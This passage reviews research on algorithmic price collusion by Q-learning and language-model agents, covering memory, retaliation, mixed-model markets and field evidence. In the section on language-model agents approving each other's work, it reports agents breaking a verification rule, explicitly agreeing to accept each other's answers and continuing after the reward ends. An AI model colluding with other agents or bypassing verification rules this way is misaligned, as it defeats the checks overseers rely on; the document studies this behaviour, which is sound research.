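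Researchers can also test for collusion by giving the sellers more time to experiment. Spurious high prices should fall as the sellers discover that undercutting is profitable, while genuine collusion should survive. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more experimentation and a lower learning rate, profits rose, contrary to what the sceptics would expect. But this is the weakest of the tests, because Xu and Zhao's results imply that even a much longer run could end before spurious prices collapse.

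### What happens when the sellers do have memory

Sellers with memory can keep prices high without genuinely colluding. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, analysed Q-learning sellers that remember the previous period's prices and stop experimenting after a fixed time. They proved that sellers who start with every value estimate at zero have a positive chance of charging a high price for ever. Their proof uses a case in which both sellers happen to choose the high price throughout the experimentation phase. The estimated value of charging that price rises while the other estimates stay at zero, so the sellers never learn that undercutting pays. They also never learn to punish a price cut, although their memory would allow it.

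The proof does not show that this is common. With two sellers and 15 prices, the minimum probability it guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625. The same process can also lock in the competitive price.

Chica and colleagues also describe Q-tables that produce the one-period version of grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. Sellers with either kind of table would charge the same prices from then on unless something disturbed them, because the punishment would otherwise never be needed.

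The researchers warn that tests for punishment can miss high prices that sellers have locked in by accident. The tests could also detect punishment where there is none. In the researchers' proof, almost all the estimates for unfamiliar situations are still zero, and sellers break ties at random. A forced price cut would therefore often make both sellers choose prices at random, which could look like a price war. Random choices don't easily explain the orderly recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed.

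Experiments with unequal memories indicate more directly how much memory matters. In Siegieda's simulations, where the monopoly price was 0.5, one seller always remembered its rival's last price. Averaged over all runs, the price was about 0.42 when the other seller did too, but only 0.23 when the other remembered nothing. Siegieda's text ranks these two cases in the opposite order, which contradicts the paper's own figures.

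Even 0.23 overstates the collusion, because most of the runs with a memoryless seller settled at one sixth, the lowest price above the sellers' cost of zero. A seller that undercuts one sixth must give the product away, and one that charges more sells nothing, so one sixth is a Nash equilibrium price of the one-period game. Only about a quarter of these runs ended at a higher price, compared with all of the runs in which both sellers had memory.

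Memory therefore made a large difference in this market, although the sellers did not both need it. The remaining quarter is not clear evidence for the sceptics, because the seller with memory could still punish price cuts and its memoryless rival could gradually learn that such cuts were unprofitable.

When the second seller also remembered its own last price, the average price rose only slightly, to about 0.44. In the 5% of these runs where prices kept cycling, the seller with more memory earned 0.132 per period and its rival earned 0.059. So extra memory can help one seller at the other's expense, as well as both at their customers' expense.

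### How much of this applies to language-model sellers

The explanations based on Q-learning do not apply directly to language-model sellers, which have no table of estimates to fill in. GPT-4, for example, had already learned in training that undercutting usually wins customers. Xu and Zhao's account of inflated estimates and their prediction of an eventual collapse depend on an updating rule that language models do not use.

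A language-model seller can still fail to experiment with prices, for instance when its notes include an instruction to keep a price that seems to work. Its rival's high price would then persist for the same reason as in the case that Chica and colleagues analysed, except that the notes would cause the lack of experimentation. Unlike a Q-learning agent that has stopped exploring, the seller could reconsider at any time.

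Copies of one model might also raise or lower their prices together. In 2021, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed that identical algorithms with no randomness can experiment at the same moments, so neither ever tests a lower price while the other's price stays the same. Two copies of a language model with similar histories might do this too, although the randomness in their answers would tend to make their prices differ.

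The sceptics' basic point applies fully to language-model sellers, because high prices do not show why a seller charges them. The planted-notes experiment by Fish and colleagues showed that written plans affect prices, but not that the sellers punish each other. A forced price cut would be a better test of punishment. Researchers could copy a seller's prompt, lower only the rival's latest price and compare the seller's next prices in the two versions. They would also need to check whether the response was harsher than ordinary competition would produce.

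## Whether collusion outlasts its incentive, its partner or its memory

Researchers can also investigate why agents collude by letting them start and then ending the reward that made collusion worthwhile, replacing one of the partners, or erasing the record of what the agents did together. If the collusion then stops, whatever was removed was helping to sustain it.

### Q-learning sellers that meet a new rival

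Calvano and colleagues paired trained Q-learning sellers with new rivals. The sellers kept updating their tables but no longer experimented at random. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken.

Sellers that have stopped learning do not return to collusion when they are paired with a new rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, froze the sellers' tables before changing their rivals. Average profit gains had been between 70% and 87% in training, but with a new rival they fell to roughly the competitive level and stayed there however long the sellers played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a larger version of this test with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random rematches. On their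 index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two rematched sellers had charged the same price in their old pairs.

Sellers trained with different rivals can settle on the same price but learn different ways to return to it after a price cut. Suppose A and its old rival learned to move from 1.54 each to 1.62 each, while B and its old rival learned to move from 1.54 each to 1.58 each. If A and B meet at 1.54, A then charges 1.62 and B charges 1.58. Both may have last seen that combination during their early random experiments, so their tables offer little more than a guess about what to do next, and that guess probably leads to another unfamiliar combination. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained Q-learning seller also failed to adapt to a language-model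 seller, and the two never reached sustained collusion in 1,000 rounds.

Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, because each strategy fits one particular rival too closely. They also trained sellers that could see only their own last price. When these sellers learned to charge high prices, they charged almost the same with a new rival. But they could not punish a rival's price cut, so Calvano and colleagues would not count this as collusion.

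Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question whether threats sustained collusion in the original pairs. They confirmed that a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but found that a forced price rise usually provoked the same drop in the rival's price. They also calculated that the best possible series of prices against each partner's fixed strategy would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the loss from not playing a best reply at about 0.2%, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering only a single changed price.

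This weakens the evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts effectively. Their response deterred the simplest price cut but not a well-planned one, so high prices survived partly because neither seller had found the better plan. The gap may also depend on how long the sellers trained. It was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment.

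### Language-model agents that approve each other's work

The main test with language-model agents is in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which uses a setting from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). In each episode, two agents each check a different piece of Python code for bugs. They exchange messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's answer.

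A rule lets an agent accept its partner's answer only on the basis of the partner's complete work log. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the partner's answer is correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own answer is correct. The answers are usually right, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting, and the reward favours breaking the rule.

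Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept, which is a broader use of the word than in the pricing studies. Accepting a correct answer earns an agent 10 points whether or not its partner accepts in return, so neither agent has a reason to cheat the other or to threaten retaliation.

Each pair of agents played for reward until both had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed copies of it with one factor changed, usually for five more episodes. The study covers 1,325 runs, which continue 15 histories from each of three models: Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

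| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

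### Stopping the reward

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward evidently started the collusion. But most pairs kept colluding without it, even when a notice at the start of every episode said that rewards were no longer paid. One Gemini agent recalled that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", then accepted. The notice reduced collusion in 8 of the 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, which could be chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt made little difference.

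Five Gemini pairs and four DeepSeek pairs had begun by explicitly agreeing to accept each other's work. All nine colluded in every episode after the notice that the reward had ended.

Persistence is less surprising here than it would be in a cartel, because the agents lost nothing by continuing. The penalty was meant to change that but gave them only a weak reason to stop. If a partner's answer is right 90% of the time, accepting earns 9 points on average and rejecting earns 1. A 10-point penalty for accepting lowers the 9 to −1, so rejecting is better by only 2 points. The agents also had only four episodes to notice the change. Adding a message that named the broken rule had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a modest one on the other two.

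A small pilot with a different task casts more doubt on the result for agents that knew the reward had stopped. Cahyono had pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents answer questions by searching a database, and five pairs started colluding. When the reward stopped without the agents being told, these pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes, close to the rate while the reward was still running. When the agents were told, the pairs colluded in only 1 of 25.

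### Replacing one agent

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory but keeping its name. Without a reward, the newcomers never accepted, so no pair colluded. But the remaining agents still accepted in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

These agents might not have noticed that they had a new partner. In a further test, GPT-6-Luna agents were told that their partner was new and remembered nothing, and they still accepted 73% of the time. None of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the replacement. A partner that kept rejecting did have some influence, since GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time with their old partners, and Gemini agents 100%.

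When the reward continued, newcomers rejected at first but often learned to accept. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

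Most of the faster return with GPT-6-Luna comes from the experienced agent already accepting often, and that agent may not have influenced the newcomer. New agents accepted 40% of the time beside an experienced agent and 31% beside another new one, a difference that could be chance. If the agents in each pair chose independently, two newcomers that each accept 31% of the time would both accept in about 10% of episodes, and an experienced agent that accepts 75% of the time and a newcomer that accepts 40% would both accept in 30%. The actual rates were 12% and 33%. Gemini newcomers did seem to be influenced, accepting 49% of the time beside an experienced agent and 22% beside another new one.

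### Erasing all or part of the record

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in all 45 histories. While the reward continued, wiping did not end collusion permanently, because the agents could learn to collude again. DeepSeek pairs with wiped memories colluded in 79% of the next five episodes.

Cahyono also deleted single parts of both agents' memories after a silent stop. The table shows how often they still colluded.

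| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases, though at rates as low as 26%. The agents seem to have stored the same lesson in several places, so that one copy could replace another. For GPT-6-Luna, deleting the reflections alone had little effect, but deleting them together with the verdict reasons cut collusion to 3%. For Gemini, deleting past messages had much less effect if the pair had made an explicit agreement. Cahyono suggests that such pairs had restated the agreement elsewhere, for instance in their verdict reasons.

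A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories tested how far back the agents needed to remember to keep colluding. After the reward silently stopped, pairs with their full history colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Pairs that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding at once, although they had just accepted each other's work. With five episodes of memory, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, from 24% in the first five episodes to zero in the next five.

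Cahyono concludes that memories of the rewarded period sustained collusion and that later, unrewarded collusion could not sustain itself. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because the pairs with five episodes of memory had almost stopped colluding before the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory. They therefore had few examples of unrewarded collusion to remember.

Memory can preserve other kinds of behaviour too. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers rewrote an agent's description of itself to make it more decisive, let it accumulate memories and then restored the original description. Another model's rating of the agent's decisiveness rose from 2 to 7, then fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the change remained. The test covered one model and five tasks. The researchers concede that their two-model follow-up cannot separate the effect of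 memory from that of adding any text to a prompt.

### Habit or precedent

Agents might keep accepting because they copy their own earlier responses. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that language models pay more attention to those responses as the history grows. Across eight tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 68.9 when the software periodically cleared most of it.

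Cahyono therefore ran a control for repetition, cutting the agents' histories before the first episode in which both had accepted. This left mostly rejections. A notice also told the agents that a summary of the partner's log was now enough. The agents accepted in 88 of their 90 first verdicts, whereas agents that merely repeated themselves would have kept rejecting.

This shows that an explicit new rule can override a habit. Habit may still have mattered after the reward stopped, because agents were told at that point that the verification rule was unchanged. The control is also weakest for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average. The memory pilot is perhaps better evidence against pure copying, because agents stopped accepting even when they could still see their latest acceptances.

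In another GPT-6-Luna pilot, colluding agents seem to have learned that a summary was good enough, without becoming more loyal to their partners or more willing to break rules in general. They accepted 50 of 60 answers without the complete log. An auditor then asked whether the log had arrived and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent said no. All 60 replies were truthful. When a partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluders accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

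### Removing the reason for breaking the rule

The agents had started accepting summaries because the message limit made it impossible to follow the official rule. Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work to see whether its partner would still accept it. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, both involving Gemini, and agents with wiped memories never did.

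This worked without anyone first catching the agents breaking the rule. However, it was an easier test than stopping the reward. The agents could now see the faults for themselves, and they earned more points by rejecting faulty work, so obeying the rule no longer conflicted with the reward. An operator could not fix a cartel this way, because high prices would still be profitable.

### Why a new partner affects the two kinds of agent differently

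Cahyono contrasts the language-model agents with the Q-learning sellers that stopped colluding when they met a new rival. A Q-learning seller has a table of values fitted to one rival's reactions, while a language-model agent has a written precedent, such as "accepting a good summary was rewarded", which can apply to anyone. This fits the earlier finding that an invented history of cooperation makes language-model agents more cooperative, because in both cases the agent acts on what the text implies.

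But the two sets of experiments differ in the task as well as the agent. A seller's best price depends on how its rival will respond, whereas accepting a correct answer is rewarded whatever the partner does. A Q-learning agent that had learned to accept would probably keep accepting with a new partner. This is consistent with Eschenbaum and colleagues' finding that sellers that saw only their own prices behaved the same way with new rivals, even though they stored their behaviour in a table. The important difference may therefore be whether an agent's behaviour depends on its partner, and collusion by a language-model seller that relies on retaliation could break down just as easily with a new rival.

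Both kinds of pair, however, stopped colluding immediately when a partner was replaced, and both could collude again if they kept learning. Both often did so faster than new pairs, although the Q-learning sellers may have settled sooner partly because they had stopped experimenting.

### An attempt to test markets

All of Cahyono's main results come from one task and models smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The agents kept complete transcripts, so the results may not apply to agents that rely on summaries or searchable stores. The study also followed only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped colluding more easily.

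Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two types of market, both with GPT-6-Luna. In the one that used the pricing game and profit prompt from Fish and colleagues, three of five markets reached collusive prices, defined as at least halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price and no more than 20% above the monopoly price. Each of those three markets then ran for ten more periods under each condition. Both sellers stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods if neither was replaced, in 9 if one was replaced and in 1 if both were. New sellers left the range by charging more, because they opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, so these counts are not good evidence that the record sustained collusion. Without a competitive starting point, the pilot could not show whether replacing sellers restores competition.

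The other market was an auction with five buyers and five sellers who could message each other. Only one of the five sessions reached a price clearly above the competitive level of $90. In every session, trade continued at the last price for ten more rounds whatever Cahyono changed. Sellers with wiped memories also kept to that price, because they could read it in the public record of past trades. With only one lot to sell per round, a seller gained nothing by undercutting, so a stable price was not a sign of collusion.

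## Whether collusion survives mixed agents and real markets

Most of the experiments described so far used sellers that were copies of one another, with the same instructions and data. In real markets, competing firms buy software from different suppliers, plan over different periods and know different amounts about each other's past prices.

### Differences in patience and information

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues tested such differences one at a time. They used Calvano and colleagues' demand formula and agents running on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent normally saw up to 100 periods of its own results and its rivals' prices, along with its latest pricing plan. They ran each combination ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at most.

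| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Models of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% |

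Prices never settled in the two Q-learning conditions, so those figures are averages of the lower price in the final period and slightly understate what the sellers charged.

The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones 0. With one of each, prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. In theory, a single short-sighted seller should end collusion, because no threat can deter a seller that puts no weight on the future. But the patient seller may have raised both prices by keeping its own high, since a short-sighted seller's best price rises when its rival charges more. Under this demand formula, a seller leading in this way earns the most by charging about 1.64, and its rival's best reply is about 1.55. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the two charged 1.65 and 1.60. Much of the 10% could therefore have arisen without any threat of retaliation.

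The test with unequal data bears more directly on memory, because it removes the rival's prices from one seller's record. Suppose a seller's rival detects a price cut with probability ρ, and both then compete for ever. If a cut brings an extra profit of G, and the end of collusion costs L per period, colluding is worthwhile when

δ ≥ G/(G + ρL).

The earlier condition for a log that loses some defections applies here to prices. The seller with full data is more tempted to cheat because its rival may not notice. At the monopoly price, G is about 0.074 and L about 0.115, so the minimum δ rises from 0.39 when the rival detects every price cut to 0.56 when it detects half and 0.87 when it detects a tenth.

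However, the sellers had a δ of 0.95, and at that value the theory allows collusion even if the rival detects only 4% of price cuts. The seller with less data could also have detected cuts from its own sales. Demand contained no randomness, so if it held its price at the monopoly level and its rival undercut it by the most profitable amount, its sales would fall by about 40%. It apparently never tried to use this evidence. In the run described in detail, it opened at 1.60 as a cautious guess and stayed there. The better-informed seller tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55, close to the best reply to 1.60 (about 1.53).

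One seller's lack of data on its rival's prices thus seems to have stopped the two from finding a high price together, rather than from enforcing one. Keppo and colleagues also did not test two sellers that both lacked the data, so their result does not separate the effect of one seller having less data than the other from the effect of the missing data itself.

### Model size and the number of sellers

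Differences in model size barely changed the price. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, both were patient and could see each other's prices, so the theory gives no reason for collusion to weaken. The mixed pair took longer to settle, averaging 458 periods compared with 195 for two large models.

In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady at around 1.82, which gave the smaller model a price to follow while it experimented. The larger model later cut its price to 1.75, and the smaller stayed near 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earned about 0.34 per period and the smaller about 0.30. The two models belong to the same family, though, so the difference between them is fairly mild.

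Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level in markets with three, four and five patient sellers. They compared all three prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. The last column instead uses the competitive price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Average price charged | Reported increase | Corrected increase |
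|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, the price was exactly what a single owner of all three firms would have charged. With four, prices settled much lower, after 542 periods on average, and with five they never settled. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but less than the reported figures suggest. Impatience is unlikely to explain the weakening, since a discount factor of 0.95 would be enough for 20 sellers of identical products to collude.

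The researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one had less data. All three averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the differences between agents made their prices more profitable by bringing them closer to that level. If both agents charged the average price, each would earn about 0.24 at 2.31 and 0.32 at 2.09. This undermines the general claim that unequal data weakens collusion.

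GPT-5-mini also responded strongly to instructions. When the prompt told two patient agents to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, barely above cost. Few firms would choose that instruction, because the agents earned about a tenth of the competitive profit.

### Markets that mix models from different companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning before each answer. The agents saw the last 20 periods and their own short notes. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 periods per run. In a market of this size, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows eight of the eleven combinations.

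| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to have higher profits than the models in them would suggest. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average opening prices, and stopped cutting its price after about 30 periods, which kept market prices high. The individual comparisons are weak evidence because none remains significant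 in Lee's main test after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The market with one of each model came close to competition, but the variety of models may have had little to do with it. The market included a GPT seller, and GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices and unsettled almost every market they joined. Lee did not test a market with three different models and no GPT. In a separate experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee cites, models chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

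Lee's most useful finding for the debate about memory is that prices stayed high even after sellers mostly stopped retaliating. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%, although they still had the rival's prices in their prompts. The seller that kept its price up lost money by doing so. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with Gemini's 59%.

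Many of these undercuts may have been small, and a deeper one might have provoked a stronger response. But some runs are hard to explain by any threat of retaliation. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, all the sellers froze their prices at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 could have earned roughly 16 times as much in the next period. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although even a permanent return to the competitive price would have earned them more.

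The agents' notes are also evidence against the idea that fear of price wars explains high prices. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Claude sellers in 4%, yet Claude sellers colluded far more with copies of themselves. DeepSeek sellers may have mentioned price wars more often because they were in them.

### One independent seller

Some firms will continue to set prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) asked what happens when one of N colluding firms replaces its AI agent with a person (*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*). They used the market from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, in which customers will pay up to 1 and the cheapest seller gets every sale. They modeled the person as a no-regret learner, who does at least as well on average as they would have with any fixed price.

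Suppose the agents all charged 1 and shared the market, so each earned 1/N. For this to be an equilibrium, no firm can gain by switching strategy, so the person also earns at most 1/N. Call this limit c. The rivals' lowest price can then be above any level p in at most a share c/p of periods, since otherwise the person could have earned more than c by always charging just under p. Adding up this limit over all prices from 0 to 1 gives an average price of at most

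c + c ln(1/c), or (1 + ln N)/N.

This is about 0.06 with 100 sellers and 0.33 with ten, compared with 1 before the change. With two sellers it is 0.85, so a single independent seller does little to protect customers in a small market. The agents' memory helps bring prices down, because they respond to the person's price cuts with the punishments that had sustained collusion.

The proof has two important conditions:

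- The firm that switches must be in the lower-earning half of the market. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the highest-earning firm can switch and the price stays close to 1.
- The other agents must keep their old strategies. If they adapt to the person, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are.

A frozen Q-learning agent would meet the second condition, but a language-model agent that rereads its history before each decision may not. Several independent sellers are a more reliable safeguard. With M independent sellers, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1) whatever the other firms do. That limit is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. These figures depend on the cheapest seller winning every customer. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments, by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner, in which prices rose as more sellers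 used algorithms.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the main field evidence, from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in their pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, describe four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

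Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted adoption from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because head offices often help their stations pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

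The increase depended on local competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. In a 2021 draft of the study, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, stations with no local rival had no significant increase. Those stations should have benefited too if the software raised margins merely by predicting demand better, so this is good evidence that adoption softened competition.

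Evidence of retaliation is less direct. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is consistent with punishment, although Clark and Ershov note that it also resembles price matching. The evidence is also partly circular, because a change in how quickly a station responded to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. That circularity does not explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

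The researchers observed prices but not what the software stored. Stations had been reporting price changes to a public database in real time since 2013, so a record of rivals' prices existed well before 2017. It is unknown what the software kept from that record or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, it could have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, with no need for retaliation.

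According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing software. The researchers take this as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. But simple Q-learning would have been much too slow. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, whereas the sellers that Calvano and colleagues tested needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn. Developers say they first train their algorithms on past data, which could speed up learning. Managers may also have taken a year to trust the software with higher prices, which would be another explanation for the delay.

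Keppo and colleagues suggest that margins rose only when all competing stations used pricing software because different algorithms cannot coordinate. The German data do not test this explanation, because a station without the software was probably setting prices by hand or by simple rules, and two stations with it may have used different products.

Algorithms can also raise prices without collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the increase. For example, if its software always reacts before its rival can, the rival gains less from undercutting. This does not seem to have happened in the German markets with two stations, where margins did not change when only one station adopted an algorithm.

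### An Australian retailer that lost access to rivals' prices

An Australian case resembles the experiment with unequal data. Petrol retailers shared prices through a service called Informed Sources. The competition regulator brought a case alleging that the service facilitated anti-competitive conduct, and the retailer Coles lost access under the settlement. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a period of unstable coordination, when one retailer kept its prices low while another kept its prices high.

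The retailers then found another way to coordinate. The leading retailer raised prices at a few stations and waited for competitors to match before continuing over several days, rather than raising them everywhere on a fixed day. Researchers can observe both the change in access to the record and what happened to prices. The case suggests that firms can replace a lost record with public signals, but it does not show whether fear of retaliation kept prices up.

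### Online sellers that reset their prices

Pricing software can also lower prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied online sellers that started using automatic repricing tools. The sellers cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by 10%.

Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11%. If both effects occurred in the same market, prices would end up close to where they started. Resetting was still fairly rare in the data, but Musolff's model predicts that if it spread, the average price over a cycle of resets and undercutting would be the monopoly price.

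This form of coordination requires very little memory. Suppose seller A's software always charges one cent less than its cheapest rival, and seller B's price has fallen to $15. If B's software resets its price to $20 every night, A's software immediately raises its price to $19.99. A's software needs only B's current price, and B's needs only a clock. Musolff's observation that rivals followed price rises does not show that they punished price cuts.

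*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that algorithms harm online customers. In its data, the association between algorithm use and prices was more favourable to customers where they had more difficulty searching for products. This is a correlation between prices and estimated algorithm use, and provides no direct evidence on memory or retaliation.

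### AI pricing across the American economy

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for broader effects using American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024. They counted a firm as using AI pricing if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that required AI skills grew more than tenfold, but never exceeded about 1.5%.

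Between 2010 and 2023, a rise of one percentage point in a firm's share of AI pricing jobs was associated with an extra 0.26% growth in its markup, measured as sales divided by the cost of goods sold. The association was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for other firm characteristics. It was concentrated in medium-sized firms and was not significant among the largest third.

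Job advertisements are an indirect measure of how firms set prices. A firm that buys pricing software may never advertise for anyone to build it, while a consultancy may hire people to set its clients' prices. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Kansas City Fed, 2026) lists Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, as the company with the most advertisements for AI pricing jobs.

Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups by better information rather than collusion. They model a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay, which lets it raise its markup even though it has no rivals to remember or punish. They did not observe the algorithms' memory or any retaliation between firms.

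### Evidence on language models in real markets

The field studies of pricing software described here do not isolate the effect of language models. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that firms had started using language models to set prices too recently to produce much public data. Their two early examples are Anthropic, which let Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines, which announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares. To detect retaliation in such markets, researchers would need to know when each firm started using a model and how its prices responded to rivals' price cuts. To test the role of memory, they would also need the prompts, notes and price histories that the model could read.

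## Whether memory can support cooperation without supporting collusion

Collusion is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense, so a record that supports useful cooperation can support collusion too. Limiting how much an agent remembers may weaken both. To separate them, a designer has to decide which facts the record contains and who can read it.

### One log for two promises

Suppose two flour wholesalers run their businesses through AI agents. They have promised to deliver flour to each other whenever one runs short, which helps the bakeries they supply. Both also charge the bakeries a high price. Both can read a log of every missed delivery and every price cut.

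If each arrangement has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, breaking either one gains a point now and loses a point in every later period if the other side responds permanently. As in the earlier calculation, each arrangement holds only if δ is at least 1/2 with a complete log, or at least 2/3 with a log that loses half of all breaches. At δ = 0.6, both arrangements hold with the complete log and neither holds with the unreliable one.

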